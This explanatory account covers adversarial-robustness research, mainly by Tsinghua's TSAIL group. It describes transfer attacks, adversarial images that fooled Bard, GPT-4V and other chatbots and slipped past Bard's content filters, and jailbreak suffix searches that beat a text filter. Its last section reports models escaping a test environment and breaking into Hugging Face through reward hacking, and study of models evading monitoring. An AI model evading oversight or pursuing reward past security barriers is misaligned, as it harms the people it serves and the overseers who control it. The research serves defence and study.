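A rival benchmark, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), soon became the standard. Croce and colleagues objected that Dong and colleagues had left out some of the strongest defences and attacks, and in a few cases had reported higher figures than the original papers. RobustBench ranks models by a single number at a fixed budget, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a practice the ARES curves were meant to replace.

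The number comes from AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled, so extreme logits like MMC's are less likely to make it fail. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, and the fourth is a black-box attack. Each attack runs only on the images the model still classifies correctly, and an image counts as correct only if the model withstands all four. This is much stricter than averaging over attacks, as the 2017 competition did.

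Tramèr and colleagues had warned against relying on automated tests, and Croce and colleagues partly accepted the point. They exclude models that have random components, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop at test time, because standard attacks often fail on these even when the model is not robust. Mixup Inference would therefore not qualify. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and list the lowest accuracy to which any attack has reduced each model.

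AutoAttack finds weaknesses that the ARES attacks missed. TRADES kept 55.8% accuracy against NAttack, but RobustBench lists it at 53.08% under AutoAttack. I think the ARES curves are better for understanding how a model fails, but a reliable worst-case test like AutoAttack matters more for deciding whether a defence works at all.

Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, agreed with TSAIL that fixed budgets are arbitrary, but found ARES too slow to be practical. They gave its running time for one ImageNet picture only as "too long", compared with 48 seconds for RobustBench. They proposed the half-distortion instead, which is the amount of change that halves a model's accuracy. It assumes that accuracy decays exponentially as distortion grows, which fitted their ImageNet models well. This assumption would not fit TRADES and PGD-AT in the ARES tests, because their accuracy curves cross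 twice and two exponential curves can cross only once. TRADES is less accurate than PGD-AT on unaltered images, more accurate at a distortion of 0.05 and less accurate again at 0.15. However, Maho and colleagues measured distortion by the average size of the change, whereas these ARES tests used its maximum.

Pang's three main later defences, all improvements to adversarial training, appear on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) reached 53.74% and *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) reached 54.39%, both only slightly above the 53.42% of another team's adversarially trained network of the same design. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) reached 63.35%, with a larger network and a million synthetic training images. The leaderboard also lists a model from the MMC paper at 43.48%.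 This must be a different model from the one whose accuracy Tramèr and colleagues reduced to almost zero, and it was presumably also trained on adversarial examples.

The top model in 2026, whose developers used 300 million synthetic images, has 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images. The oldest adversarially trained model on the list, from 2018, has 44.04% accuracy under attack. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), none of the 98 robust models in this ranking dates from after 2024, so progress seems to have slowed, or at least moved elsewhere. The best score on CIFAR-100 is only 42.66%.

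### The 2023 benchmark

TSAIL's second benchmark, ARES-Bench, adopted AutoAttack and kept the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues tested 55 ImageNet models and trained some of the most robust ones themselves. At a budget of 4/255, their best model, the large Swin Transformer Swin-L, had 62.3% accuracy on 1,000 images, compared with 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, and 49.6% for the best model they took from RobustBench.

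Much of the improvement came from architecture and size, but training details mattered too. A smaller Swin model went from 48.7% to 55.6% as Liu and colleagues added four standard techniques. Most of the gain, 5.2 points, came from Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Another technique, weight decay, keeps a network's parameters small. Pang's *Bag of Tricks* had found it important on CIFAR-10, but in these tests increasing it reduced robustness, from 55.4% with none to 53.7% at the highest value. Liu and colleagues think modern architectures and heavy data augmentation already prevent the overfitting that weight decay was meant to control.

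They also measured how well the models handled changes not made by an attacker, such as blur, unusual viewpoints and drawings. Adversarial training usually lowered accuracy on these images. For ConvNeXt-L, average accuracy over ten image collections fell from 51.0% to 44.4%, and accuracy on a collection of unusually difficult photographs fell from 41.3% to 14.1%. Accuracy rose on sketches, and on art and cartoons it rose from 53.5% to 59.4%. The likely reason is that adversarially trained models rely more on shape and less on texture, which helps with drawings but not with unfamiliar viewpoints.

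Outside researchers have since confirmed the accuracies of four of these models, including Swin-L. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, then tested whether the models classified images as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of the models confidently choose different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between those labels. On pictures designed around a given model, that model matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. The majority choice of other participants matched people's choices at least 85% of the time.

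The test was severe because the pictures targeted each model's own weaknesses. But 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures agreed with people only 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The difference between networks and people that first drew Dong to the subject persists in models that resist small perturbations well.

In all these benchmarks, the attacker can edit the image file directly. An attacker facing a camera has to change something in the scene, and the change must still work at different distances and angles and in different lighting. Dong told DeepTech that from 2020 to 2022 the group worked mainly on such physical-world problems, attacking and testing face recognition and self-driving systems and fixing the weaknesses it found. By then, Dong said, research on the basic algorithms had largely converged, and the group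 knew which approaches worked.

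## From image classifiers to Bard, GPT-4V and language models, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 companies began adding image input to their chatbots. TSAIL had just developed a new ensemble attack, Dong told DeepTech, and the group found within a few days of testing that it also worked on commercial chatbots.

### The common weakness attack

The group's 2017 attack combined its surrogate models by averaging their logits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, argue that averaging ignores the differences between surrogates, which matters when the attacker has only a few. They look instead for a "common weakness", an altered image that is close to a minimum of each surrogate's loss and around which those losses are flat.

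Let Lᵢ be the loss that the attacker wants to lower on model i, so that a low value means a badly wrong answer, and let pᵢ be the nearest image at which Lᵢ has a local minimum. Near pᵢ the loss is roughly

Lᵢ(x) ≈ Lᵢ(pᵢ) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)

where the matrix Hᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves. The first term offers little room for improvement, because a network's local minima tend to be about equally low. The second term is the penalty for missing the minimum. In one dimension it is ½hd², where h is the curvature and d the distance from the minimum. With h = 2 and d = 3 the penalty is 9. Halving the curvature reduces it to 4.5, and halving the distance reduces it to 2.25.

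The attacker can't measure either quantity on a hidden model. But if the surrogates' minima lie close together, the hidden model probably has one nearby, and if the loss is flat there, a small miss raises it only slightly. The group proved the link between close minima and transfer only for a simple case, and otherwise relied on experiments.

Each round of the attack has three steps:

1. Move the image slightly in the direction that makes the attack worse on the whole ensemble. Improving the attack from this bad position steers it towards flat regions.
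2. Visit the surrogates one at a time, taking a small step that lowers each one's loss. Going in sequence favours directions on which the surrogates' gradients agree, and the group shows that such agreement limits the average distance to their minima.
3. Add the total movement to a running total, as in the momentum attack, and move the image by the sign of that total.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 31 models with a budget of 16/255. Their six surrogates were four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks, one of them a small transformer called XCiT. The success rate against a larger, adversarially trained XCiT rose from about 20% with momentum alone to about 72% with the new attack. The small XCiT had already provided the relevant information, but the four ResNets outweighed it when the surrogates were averaged. The success rate against the group's 2017 denoiser rose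 from 76.2% to 95.6%. Each round takes twice as much computation as a round of the momentum attack, but the new attack did better even with half as many rounds.

### Bard, GPT-4V, Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot

A multimodal model usually passes an image through a vision encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a language model then writes its answer from the embedding. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, attacked the encoder. They had no access to Bard's, so they used three public ones (ViT-B/16, CLIP and BLIP-2) as surrogates and moved the image's embedding as far as possible from the original:

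maximise Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x₀)‖²

Here fᵢ is surrogate encoder i and x₀ is the original photograph. They altered 100 photographs from the 2017 competition's dataset, using a perturbation budget of 16/255. They ran 500 steps of the common weakness attack combined with another team's method, which varies the image's frequencies. Then they asked each chatbot to describe the altered photographs. They counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot got the main object wrong, and ignored mistakes about colour, background or the number of objects.

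| Chatbot | Main object wrong | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% |

No chatbot got more than 4% of the original photographs wrong. When shown altered photographs, Bard described a stone castle as two men and a panda's face as a woman's face.

Dong and colleagues call Bard the most robust of the four. Bing Chat got only four more images wrong than Bard, but it also refused to describe many more. Of the images each chatbot described, Bard got 23% wrong and Bing Chat 37%. GPT-4V never refused and tended to give vague descriptions instead, which may partly explain its higher error rate.

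A second attack targeted the whole system by pushing three open multimodal models towards a chosen false sentence. It fooled Bard on only 10% of images, perhaps because commercial and open systems differ more in their language models than in their encoders. Attacks on encoders worked better when they used several at once. In a trial with 20 images, attacks using a single encoder fooled Bard on at most one image, attacks using a pair fooled it on two or three, and the attack using all three fooled it on four. The study also found that altered images could get past the filters Bard used to block faces and violent or pornographic pictures.

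DeepTech says the group was the first to break GPT-4o and Gemini, and Dong dates the work to September 2023. That month the group tested Bard, Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot, and it added GPT-4V on October 13. OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May 2024, and the group tested it later that year along with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in early 2024, which may explain part of the confusion. The group was also not quite the first to try adversarial images on Bard, since *How Good is Google Bard's Visual Understanding?* (2023) had reported a few failures in July of that year.

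### Does size make models robust?

The group attacked Bard partly to find out whether robustness was one of the new abilities that large models were said to gain once they reached a certain size. Dong didn't expect large models to be much more robust than small networks, because Dong saw both as statistical learners that model the probability distribution of their data.

This is a good reason not to assume robustness, but it can't show that size makes no difference. Two models can learn by the same principle and still differ greatly in robustness, as ordinary and adversarially trained networks do. The Bard study couldn't show whether size matters either, because the four chatbots differed in much more than size.

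The group's next study scaled up the attack instead of the target. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used between 1 and 64 image classifiers as surrogates and tried to make other models see a chosen object, such as a cat or a ship. The attack success rate fitted the formula

success rate = α log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates and α and C depend on the target. Each doubling of T therefore adds the same number of percentage points, at least until the rate gets close to 100%. Plain momentum did not follow this trend. With many surrogates, their gradients increasingly cancelled out and the attack stalled, whereas the common weakness attack avoided the problem.

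To attack commercial models, Liu and colleagues altered each image so that its embeddings from 12 CLIP encoders moved towards those of a picture of the chosen object. They counted an attack as successful when the model's description mentioned the object. The table gives averages over five objects.

| Model | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.6% | 77.8% |
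| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.0% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 38.0% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 43.6% | 83.8% |

The abstract reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4o. At the larger budget, the rate was above 90% for cats, ships and birds, but 52% for cars. At the smaller budget, Liu and colleagues also used a stricter test that rejected visibly distorted images, and the success rate was still above 30% for most objects.

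Llama 3.2 has about 13 times as many parameters as DeepSeek-VL, but the attack succeeded only about five percentage points less often on it. In a separate test of three small open models, the smallest, Phi-3-vision, was the most robust. These comparisons are rough because the models also differ in their encoders and training data, but they don't suggest that larger models are much more robust.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI similarly concluded in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that more pretraining had brought little or no robustness unless developers also used adversarial training. They tested whether models resist attacks better when they reason for longer. When the rules were clear, such as ignoring any text between two markers, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

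OpenAI tested its reasoning model o1 on images made by the group. Dong told DeepTech that OpenAI had used the group's attack methods, but Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI used ready-made test images from the project page *Attack Bard* (2023), which they gave to a version of o1 that accepts images. They did not rerun the attack against o1, so this was a fairly weak test. Longer reasoning improved accuracy, but *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the error rate fell only from 46% to 39%.

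McDonald and colleagues, most of them at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, then ran their own tests on the group's 200 images. The table shows accuracy on the original and altered versions. The last column shows results when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | Adversarial training | Original | Altered | Altered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 69.5% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
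| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 61.5% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Extensive | 62.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | None | 63.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | None | 57.0% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two large models had to choose among 1,000 labels and the smaller ones among 30, so their scores are not directly comparable, but each model's drop from the original to the altered images is still informative. Qwen, with 72 billion parameters, lost 44 points, while Delta2-LLaVA lost none. On altered images, reasoning produced a statistically significant gain only for the two adversarially trained models. McDonald and colleagues suggest that a model must perceive an altered image reasonably well before reasoning about it can help.

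Dong was therefore right that size alone does not make models robust, at least against these images, but size does seem to help when combined with adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 model with about a billion parameters that kept 71% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255 after adversarial training on about five billion examples. TSAIL's best model in 2023 kept 62.3%.

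### Attacks on text

Dong sees the same underlying weakness in images and text. Both are inputs with very many dimensions, and some small changes to them change the output greatly. Text is harder to attack because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can follow the gradient and raise a pixel value by 1, but can't move a token slightly towards another. The gradient may point to a set of numbers that matches no token.

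The attacker has to search instead. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 2.5 million ways to change a single token in a 20-token passage. A small change is also harder to define, since replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Discrete tokens give the model substantial protection. When Zaremba and colleagues let an attacker feed in arbitrary numbers in place of tokens, a few such inputs were enough for the attack to succeed almost every time.

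In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), Huanran Chen, who also led the common weakness work, and colleagues studied how well language models resist the strongest possible attack. They focused on jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. Their attack adds a suffix to the request and improves the suffix by trying many token replacements.

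The attack combines known techniques but applies them more carefully to the defended system. Chen and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B behind a filter that blocks unnatural-looking text. It succeeded on 88.0% of harmful requests with 100 search steps and 99.3% with 500. With 100 steps, success fell to 8.0% when they ignored the filter during the search, much as early attacks on the group's denoiser had failed because they ignored the denoiser. Success fell to 9.3% when they did not ensure that the model would split the finished text into the same tokens as during the search.

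They then tested seven defences on three models, using 50 harmful requests. With the four deterministic defences, which always treat the same input the same way, the models refused none of the requests, apart from one model that refused 2%. With the three defences that randomly alter the input before it reaches the model, the models still refused 62% to 88% of requests.

Chen and colleagues don't trust the higher figures. They expected low robustness because a 20-token suffix is long enough to change what a request means, and they concluded that the randomness was obstructing the search. So they calculated how much protection random changes can guarantee.

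A simple case shows how such a guarantee works. Suppose a safety detector checks many copies of a request, each with 90% of its tokens hidden at random, and blocks the request if it finds harm in more than half of them. If an attacker changes d tokens, all of them are hidden in a share 0.9ᵈ of the copies, and those copies look the same as before. At worst, the attacker fools the detector on every other copy. If the detector originally found harm in a share g of the copies, it still finds harm in at least

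g − (1 − 0.9ᵈ)

With g = 0.99 and d = 6, this is 0.52, so the detector still blocks the request. With d = 7, it is 0.47, and the guarantee fails.

Chen and colleagues extend this reasoning to defences that replace tokens at random, where the altered copies of two different requests overlap in more complicated ways. They treat the worst case as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing the best set of items within a limit. For a detector built on GPT-4o, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the request. For one built on Llama 3 8B, it covered an average of 6.41 changed tokens within an added suffix. Both averages are well below the 20 tokens used in the attacks, and the guarantees cover only the detectors, not the models that write the answers.

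### STAIR

Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests at once. A jailbreak that gets past the first few words of the refusal can often get a full answer. Stronger safety training also tends to make the model less useful, a trade-off known as the alignment tax. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to examine a request step by step before deciding how to respond. According to Dong, OpenAI's o1 inspired this approach.

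The first stage fine-tunes a model on 20,000 worked examples that GPT-4o has rewritten as a series of reasoning steps followed by an answer. In the second stage the model generates its own training data. At each point in its reasoning it tries several next steps, carries them through to final answers and rates those answers for helpfulness H and safety S, each from −1 to 1. The reward is

R = S · H + 2S

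A safe and helpful answer (S = 1, H = 1) gets a reward of 3, and a safe refusal with the lowest helpfulness score gets 1. An unsafe answer gets −1 if it is useless and −3 if it is as helpful as possible. Any safe answer therefore scores higher than any unsafe one, and helpfulness raises the reward only when the answer is safe. Training makes the steps that led to higher rewards more likely, and Zhang and colleagues repeat the process three times.

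The optional third stage trains a second model to score partial reasoning. When a user asks a question, this second model picks the best of several attempts.

Zhang and colleagues measured safety with StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, which they disguised using two jailbreak methods. STAIR raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.73 for the best alternative. Choosing among several attempts raised the score further to 0.94, about the same as Claude 3.5. STAIR also made the model more useful, raising its win rate by 13.11 points on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. Qwen 2 7B's win rate rose by 6.25 points.

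STAIR's main drawback is its speed. Dong said it is slower than an immediate decision, but thought this would matter less as more models reason anyway. Choosing among several attempts takes even longer, since the model has to generate all of them.

The scores come from jailbreaks that disguise a request in ordinary language, which is a weaker test than the white-box search Chen and colleagues used. OpenAI's results also suggest that reasoning has limits. Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning made o1 better at resisting a collection of known jailbreaks but helped little against an AI attacker that kept rewording harmful requests. The attacker often removed the obvious bad intent, leaving a question whose answer might not break any rule.

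DeepTech also reports that STAIR was used in the safety alignment of DeepSeek-R1, but doesn't say who used it. STAIR probably wasn't used on DeepSeek's original model, because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and STAIR appeared in February. The STAIR experiments trained only Llama and Qwen models, so the claim most likely refers to a later, modified version of R1.

### Agents and loss of control

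Since 2025 the group has worked increasingly on agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act in the world. Dong told DeepTech that agents' mistakes may be impossible to undo. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dong saw this as reward hacking, meaning that the models pursued a high score and treated the security barriers as obstacles to it.

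Dong now also studies loss of control, in which a model acts outside the control of people and monitoring systems and that control is hard to restore. The group wants to know which conditions and abilities could lead to this, whether people would notice, and whether a model that detects monitoring would try to evade it. Dong said in July that no leading model had shown signs of a complete loss of control, but that early signs such as deception already deserved study.
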